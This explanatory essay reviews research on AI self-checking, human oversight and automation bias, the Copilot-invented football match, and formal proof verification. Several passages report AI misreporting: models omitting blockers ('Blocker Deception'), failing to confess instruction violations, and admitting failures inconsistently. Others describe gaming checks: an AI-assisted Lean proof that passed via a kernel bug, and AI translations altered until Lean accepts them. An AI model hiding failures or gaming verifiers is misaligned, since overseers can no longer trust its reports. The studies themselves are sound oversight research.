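*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find mistakes in longer work. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks as an agent, taking many steps by itself, such as reading files and editing code. Another copy of the same model then estimated the probability that the finished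 change, or patch, was correct. A patch counted as correct if it passed automatic tests, which the second copy could not run.

The researchers also collected estimates at three points during the work and before it began, when the copy saw only the task and the existing code. In one version of the final review, they told the copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
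|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success rates. Their estimates were also nearly useless for choosing which patches to trust. The best AUROC for estimates made after the work was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

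In all three models, estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although these differences could be due to chance too. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In a task about a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success was 45% before any work, with a warning that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The estimate was 82% after the reviewing copy saw a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

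*Beyond Calibration* found the opposite on mathematics problems, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was much more informative after it had solved the problem. This may be because solving a mathematics problem can produce evidence about the answer, for example when two methods agree, while reading a patch without running it produces much less.

Searching for bugs sometimes helped models recognize a faulty patch. In an ordinary review, one model gave a patch for a library catalog an 85% chance of success. When told to look for bugs, it found that a later step would drop the new information and lowered its estimate to 25%. The patch did fail. But across all the patches GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed, the search lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, 11 and 12 points. This improved calibration, though much less than simple rescaling did, and didn't help identify the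 bad patches. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These larger drops for failed patches would be useful if they held up in a larger study, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. A team that stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell sharply would have stopped tasks that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

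Coding agents can usually run tests, so these results probably understate how well they can check their code. The results do show how much a model can tell from reading alone. Many high-consequence documents, such as discharge summaries, can't be run like code, so reading is almost the only way to check them.

### Newer agents and simpler tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, asking each to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were better calibrated, but their discrimination improved only on the 26 customer-service tasks, which included changing bookings and issuing refunds. It did not improve on the 165 assistant tasks, which involved searching the web and handling files.

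Some of the improvement in calibration may be due to newer models succeeding more often. A model that gives every task a 75% chance of success is overconfident by 40 percentage points if it succeeds 35% of the time. If its successor gives the same estimate but succeeds 75% of the time, it is no longer overconfident, even though it is no better at telling which tasks it failed.

Faulty tests can also make a model look overconfident, because a correct, high-confidence answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those 24, calibration clearly improved. But it would take a great many faulty tests to explain the 40-point gap in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

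Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. This makes self-checking harder, because a model can't find its mistakes just by recognizing which tasks are difficult.

They recommend requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. They argue that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The formula for the residual error rate supports this. If a reviewer catches 75% of errors and spoils no correct work, the model can make four times as many errors as an unsupervised one for the same residual rate. The hospital could therefore let a model draft summaries for a doctor long before it let the same model send prescriptions to the pharmacy, provided the doctor catches 75% of the errors.

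### A signal inside the model

A model can sometimes reject its own answer, even though it usually gives the one it computed to be most likely. People do something similar when they can't recall an actor's name, guess, and recognize at once that the guess is wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent in two open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

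They asked Gemma 7,227 trivia questions, showed it each of its answers, and had it say whether the answer was correct. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma called it correct** | 740 | 167 |
| **Gemma called it wrong** | 15 | 78 |

When Gemma said one of its answers was wrong, it was right 84% of the time, so its objections deserve attention. Its approval was much less informative. Gemma approved 68% of its wrong answers, and 18% of the answers it approved were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers.

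A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. Kumaran and colleagues took Gemma's activations at the line break just after its answer, before Gemma was asked to check it. They fitted a simple formula to these activations to predict whether Gemma would judge the answer correct. Among the wrong answers, the formula separated the errors Gemma would flag from those it would endorse with an AUROC of 0.96. The best prediction from outward signs, including Gemma's stated confidence, reached 0.72.

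To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers obscured the answer in the checking request, which almost eliminated error detection. Restoring the original activations at that one line break recovered about three quarters of the lost detection. So Gemma had already evaluated its answer, at least in part, before it received the checking request.

The formula predicted Gemma's assessment of its answer rather than the answer's accuracy, so it does not show that engineers could find every error by reading the model's internal signals. For most of the errors that Gemma assessed as correct, the internal signal was favorable too, so a monitor reading it would probably have missed them.

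Gemma raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2% when given a second try, a better result than Huang and colleagues saw on reasoning problems. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was correct only about a third of the time. Its stated confidence did not predict which replacements would be correct, and its activations predicted this only weakly (AUROC 0.61).

### When the mistake seems to be someone else's

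Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a model's own errors are by definition the ones most plausible to it. A fairer test would keep the mistake the same and change only its apparent source.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other trials, they also repeated the false step word for word as a user message, calculator output or a note in the system's memory. They then counted how often the model explicitly rejected the step.

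On arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected an incorrect step 53% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and 93% when it also appeared as a user's message. Llama's rejection rate rose from 0% to 87% when the step also appeared as a memory note. Labeling the step in at least one of these ways significantly increased the rejection rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the increase didn't come merely from drawing attention to it. General warnings that earlier steps might contain errors also had little effect.

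Chen and colleagues think training causes this. Developers train models extensively to respond to input from users and tools, but much less to treat a line of their own reasoning as a claim they can reject.

The final answers hardly changed, because the models had often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false step. Explicitly rejecting that step still matters to a person who reads the reasoning or reuses part of it. But the researchers knew which line to repeat because they had planted each mistake. A hospital that knew which line of a summary was wrong could correct it without asking the model.

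The hospital could easily start a new conversation and present the whole summary as a colleague's work. However, Kaddour and colleagues already presented each patch to the reviewing copies as another agent's work, and the copies could still barely tell good patches from bad ones. Labeling work as someone else's may make a model more likely to reject errors it can recognize, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge needed to recognize them.

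### Admitting a failure

A model may also detect a failure and leave it out of its report. Developers can try to train models not to do this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that wrote a report after its main answer. In it, the model listed the instructions it should have followed and stated whether it had followed them and what it was unsure about. OpenAI scored this "confession" only for honesty, and its contents could not affect the main answer's score.

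In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it wrote that it had not kept to the counts.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. If it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to the model not realizing it had made a mistake.

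That is reassuring about deception but much less so about error. If a model has copied 5 mg from the wrong page and has no sign that it did so, its confession to the doctor would list no problems, and she could verify that only by checking the summary herself. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and did the training on a small scale.

Ordinary training can also leave to chance whether a model admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), using puzzles in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit when it had failed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score, and rewarded only correct solutions.

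Feng and colleagues repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even when the researchers kept the data and random seed the same and changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which affects rounding, the share of failures admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%.

The variation doesn't seem to be specific to admitting failure. Use of the phrase "Thanks for the question" varied just as widely when nothing in training determined when to use it, and became almost perfectly consistent once the researchers tied it to a clear rule. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts halved the variation between training runs, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the variation by two thirds without reducing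 the number of puzzles solved.

Feng and colleagues didn't test confession training, which directly rewards models for admitting failures. Their models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Smaller trials with two other model families didn't show the same large variation. Still, a hospital can't assume that an updated model with the same accuracy will report its failures as often as the old one, so it has to test each release.

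In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

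In the hospital, the missing file might be the kidney test, and the doctor would know to look for it only if the model reported that it was missing. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models often had the information and didn't report it, which is easier to fix than an error they never detected. But customers who use the models through other software may not have those instructions.

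### How far the results apply to the newest models

Apart from OpenAI's own tests, none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rates and degree of overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues reported are almost certainly out of date. A model that completes most of those tasks has much less room to overestimate its success rate.

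Models may also get better at checking their own work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models trained to reason at length tended to need less help from the labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B rejected the false step 77% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did so every time in a small trial. However, these were planted arithmetic errors, which are easier to spot than a misunderstanding of the task.

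Li suggests that stronger models may make fewer mistakes but deeper ones. In the mathematics experiment with three older models, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while 77% of the more accurate DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. A model can catch a slip by redoing the calculation, but if it misreads a problem, it may misread it the same way when it checks. This evidence is thin because DeepSeek-Chat made few errors and the models classified their own mistakes. Still, the idea is consistent with the finding that discrimination did not improve on Rabanser and colleagues' assistant tasks.

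The only way to find out whether a new model can spot its own mistakes is to collect some of them, mix them with its correct work, and see which it flags. Collecting enough mistakes gets harder as models improve. If only 0.4% of a model's summaries contain a serious dose error, a hospital would have to check about 25,000 summaries against the records to find 100 such errors.

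## Do people catch the errors that models miss?

Few organizations check thousands of outputs before they start using a model. Most rely on an employee to notice mistakes while reading each output as it arrives. In the hypothetical hospital, the reviewing doctors caught three quarters of the dose errors. That figure was invented, and people in recent experiments usually caught a much smaller share of errors.

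### Watching a machine that is usually right

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. In one experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

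The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 12 times in 40. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained part of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires understanding. Both fade without practice, so an operator who mostly watches is less prepared for the hardest moments than someone who does the whole job every day.

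Doctors at colonoscopy clinics in Poland may have lost skill in this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22% of the patients they examined without the aid afterward. The researchers only compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

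Errors also become harder to notice as they become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A doctor who reads thirty summaries a day would see a serious dose error more than once a day if the model's error rate were 4%, but only about once every eight days if it were 0.4%. The more accurate model would still be safer. Even if she noticed none of its errors, 0.4% of summaries would be wrong after review, compared with 1% if she caught three quarters of the other model's errors.

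### What an average can hide

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled those people face when overseeing AI, such as whether a claim is accurate, a model is lying, or an agent's plan is unsafe. The researchers chose questions that both people and models often get wrong, so the error rates are higher than in most everyday use.

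Three workers answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the panel's. Some panels worked without AI help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. For the rest, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others to the worker.

Panels did worse with a model's help on the questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. The panels' accuracy across all questions doesn't show these drops, because it changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's.

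Scaled to 1,000 questions, the results for Sonnet are roughly as follows:

| | Right, where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Right, where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Panel with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With suggestions, the panels got 48 more questions right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so their total barely changed. But they corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. The 48 extra right answers didn't help catch errors, because Sonnet had already answered those questions correctly.

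Giving people alternatives did not solve the problem. In a test of spotting lies, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on its list was right, workers picked the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. The workers couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. More likely, the wrong answer that Sonnet ranked first also seemed best to them.

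In one set of tasks, the help made panels worse at recognizing unsafe plans. Panels working alone missed about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 19% with Sonnet's help and 15% with Gemini's.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of workers could explain part of the drop. They also compared the panels with each model's separate answers, not with the exact advice the workers saw. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping workers. Still, the drop appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

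### Physicians and a failing classifier

A randomized trial avoids some of these doubts. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classed each as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. An AI system gave a recommendation for each sound. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% of the first ten were right, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none.

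The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants caught 58% of the errors. Because there were only two possible answers, random guessing would have caught 50%, only slightly fewer.

Participants could do better than this without the AI. A randomly chosen half had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks. Their confidence in their first answers did fall, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Afterward, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed it.

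Review didn't help in the first block either. The AI was right 90% of the time, but the people using it were right only 81% of the time because they overruled some of its correct recommendations. A hospital would have gotten better results by accepting the AI's answers in the first block and the physicians' own answers in the last, but to make that switch, someone would have had to notice that the system was failing.

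Participants had only the recordings, visual displays of the sound and a few details about each patient. They couldn't examine the patients or look up their blood pressure. The AI also got worse much faster than most real products would. In the last block, the researchers deliberately took the visual displays from a different recording, which should have warned participants that something was wrong but may also have confused them.

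### Giving up "I don't know"

A reviewer can ask for help if she recognizes that she is unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice takes away this doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question. Some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all these questions wrong.

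In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined:

| Experiment | People | No AI | AI available | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI available, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
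| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The AI must therefore have led people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants who weren't paid for accuracy rated theirs at 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

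These questwere designed as traps, and deferring to a machine that is usually right would often be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is mostly correct. Film trivia is also very different from prescribing. But the result matters for review because reviewers are most useful when the model is wrong, and in these experiments wrong advice made people more confident.

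### From a check to a repair

People can look busy while reviewing and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people as each worked on six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks didn't detect. They warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

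One task was to add up a customer's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds, so a $50 charge and a $50 refund gave a balance of $50 instead of zero. Participants could catch this by testing a charge with a refund, but not by rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. They traced how far each review got:

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it |
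|---|---|
| The person did some check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| The person repaired the defect | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 out of 71, or 39%. People did an extra check in all but six tasks, so most failures were not due to laziness. The largest share of missed defects came from checks too general to expose them, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks, people had the evidence on the screen but didn't realize what it meant.

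Participants were usually confident in code that still contained the defect. In 34 of these 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers repaired 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. Participants repaired 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. If the hospital's doctors caught only 39% of dose errors, 2.4% of summaries would still contain one after review, almost five times the rate when doctors write the summaries themselves.

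### The football match that never took place

In November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, from Israel, in Birmingham. West Midlands Police expected disorder and recommended that Maccabi's fans not attend. On October 16 the safety advisory group that the city council had convened for the match agreed. The ban caused a national controversy, and some of the police's evidence later turned out to have come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

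Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described in a letter to Parliament how one error spread. On September 5 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to look up Maccabi's last match in the UK, and it returned a match against West Ham United that never took place. The manager emailed this to the officer planning the operation, who put it in his plan, and on September 17 the manager included it in a briefing to senior officers. The match then appeared in a written report for the advisory group, with the date given as November 9, 2023. West Ham played Olympiacos, a Greek club, that evening.

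The group imposed the ban eight days before the October 24 meeting that the report was for, so the false match can't have persuaded it to do so. But the group's chair had said that the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in place. These details come from *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary.

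Other claims from AI reached the group before the ban. On October 9 its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. The police's reply included several questionable claims about violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The police didn't repeat these inaccuracies at the meeting on October 16, but Cooke concluded that the commanders would have had them in mind when making their recommendation.

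At least four sets of people could have caught the nonexistent match: the planning officer, the senior officers at the briefing, those who approved the report, and the advisory group. But their checks weren't independent, because each reviewer received the claim from a colleague and apparently assumed that someone had checked it. Any of them could have found the error in a minute by looking at West Ham's past results. Cooke also found that some of the report's contents had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, so nobody had properly validated them.

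Automation bias was probably not the only cause. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and attributed only the false match to Copilot. Another was the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match, when Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. Reviewers are more likely to miss an invented fact when it supports a conclusion they already favor.

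Even direct questions didn't quickly reveal the source. On December 1 the chief constable told the Home Affairs Committee that the match had come from "social media scraping", and on January 6 he said it had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later, and the committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. He has since stepped down (Sky Sports, *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). In August the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced an investigation into him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

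### What might make review work better

One popular remedy is to have people form their own judgment before they see the AI's. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar techniques made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Any participant who switched to the AI's answer in that block gave up a correct one.

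Judging first might still help if people couldn't revise their answers alone and disagreements with the AI went to a second physician, as Amoei and colleagues propose. Under that rule, every correct first answer in the last block would have led to a second opinion. Schlicker and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. They suggest that hospitals and developers also monitor the system's results across many patients, because they are better placed than a busy physician to notice a decline.

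Rewarding accuracy helped a little in the film experiments. In experiment 3, people with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when 10 cents was at stake on each, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. The paid participants with AI declined only 8% of the questions, so they got about 76% wrong and lost an average of 36 cents. Those without AI lost about 3 cents. Larger rewards might work better, but doctors already have much more at stake when they approve a dose.

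Planting errors in the work can measure how many a reviewer catches, and it might also keep her alert. The coding study offers indirect evidence for the second effect. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They repaired 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after. They weren't more likely to do an extra check, but their checks more often led them to recognize the defect. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

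Any alertness may wear off quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests the hospital should plant errors every day instead of once a year. With a model that made a serious dose error in 0.4% of summaries, adding one summary with a planted error for every 20 real ones would give each doctor an error to find more than once a day, though they would have to read 5% more summaries.

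The remedy with the most promising evidence is to look for something that would show the output is wrong. Participants in the coding study repaired the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they first produced evidence of it, and in two of the other 36. Better programmers may be more likely to think of a test that reveals the defect, so teaching everyone to write such tests might not produce equally large gains. But the results indicate that reviewers need help finding evidence of defects. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could point out which requirements the automatic checks haven't covered.

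Reviewers also seem to do better when they see evidence without the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but no verdict. In the hospital, the software could show the doctor every mention of the blood thinner in the record, hide the dose in the summary, and ask her to enter the current dose herself. If she typed 2.5 mg and the summary listed 5 mg, the software would hold the prescription until someone resolved the difference. She would then be working out the patient's dose from the record instead of judging whether a well-written summary looked right.

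### When people do add something

People can correct many of a model's errors when they work separately from it. In Shi and colleagues' study, panels working without a model's help correctly answered more than a third of the questions that Sonnet missed. Some of that was luck, because some tasks, such as judging whether a plan is safe, have only two possible answers. But the panels' errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped with each other. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means two sources fail on exactly the same questions, the overlap was 0.41 between the panels and a model and 0.60 between the two models.

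If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either source had it, combining the panels with a model would give 78% to 79% accuracy on the questions set aside for testing, compared with 75% for combining the two models. The panels were made up of online workers paid $15 for about an hour's work. A specialist who can examine the patient would probably bring more knowledge that the model lacks.

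It is hard to know whether to choose the people's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source alone. Neither source's confidence was a good enough guide. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement within the human panels had an AUROC of 0.64.

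Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, probably because they could better tell when to overrule it. As models overtake people at more tasks, fewer reviewers will have that advantage. A reviewer can still contribute by checking facts the model had no access to, such as which pills a patient has at home.

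## Can tests, proofs and second models do the checking?

Some checks don't depend on the judgment of a model or a reviewer. If such a check reliably finds a model's errors, the model doesn't need to identify them itself. Mathematicians already rely on the strongest such check, formal proof.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, which he credits with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line every two seconds, 40 hours a week, would take about four and a half years. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*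 (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called a kernel checks every step against those rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Any mistakes Claude made during the search don't matter if the finished proof passes.

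Trust in the result therefore depends on the kernel, which can have bugs, and on the statement it checked. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about number sequences. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it passed only because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to an account skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it.

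A second kernel, nanoda, didn't have that bug but had a different one, and according to Lean's release notes (2026), a single false proof could exploit both. Independent checkers seldom fail together by accident, but they give less protection against a proof that a person or a model has designed to get past them. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several kernels, including two that have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof.

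The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but don't exclude zero. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of it exists. A true statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might assume so.

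This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

Even a valid formal proof of the right theorem may not confirm the written proof published with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. When an AI translates a text into Lean, it can change the meaning until Lean accepts the code.

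### Why a prescription has no proof

A formal proof needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, and some practical decisions have one. According to the Lean project, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may open which files. The written rules fully determine whether an employee may open a file. Even so, Amazon tests whether the software its customers use matches the model of Cedar it has proved correct.

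"The right dose for this patient" has no such definition. The hypothetical hospital could prove that its software never prints a dose above the licensed maximum, but 5 mg is below the maximum, so the wrong summary would pass. The hospital could write a stricter rule that ties the dose to the kidney test. A proof would then show that the dose is right if the test result in the software is right, but someone or something would still have to find that result in the forty pages.

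Many high-consequence decisions depend on facts that logic can't establish. A benefits agency can write its income limits as exact rules, but no proof can show that an applicant has no second job. An arrest or a weapon strike likewise depends on who is in view and what they are doing.

### Tests and lookups

Tests are weaker than proofs because they try only some cases, which is how the billing code that ignored refunds passed its automatic checks. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues gave a popular set of programming tasks 80 times as many tests. The share of model-written programs that passed fell by up to 29%, because the added tests caught faults that the original ones had missed.

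A database lookup compares a statement with a record kept elsewhere. It takes little effort, and its result doesn't depend on fatigue or on how confident the statement sounds. But it can check only what the database contains. A lookup in a legal database would catch a court case that a chatbot had invented, but not a real case cited for something the judge never said. In the hospital, the pharmacy lookup that catches the 5 mg would miss a summary that left out last year's stomach bleed, because a list of prescriptions doesn't record bleeds.

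Evidence of an error is often already available, but nobody uses it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude read and classified the runs, so these percentages depend on a model's judgment.

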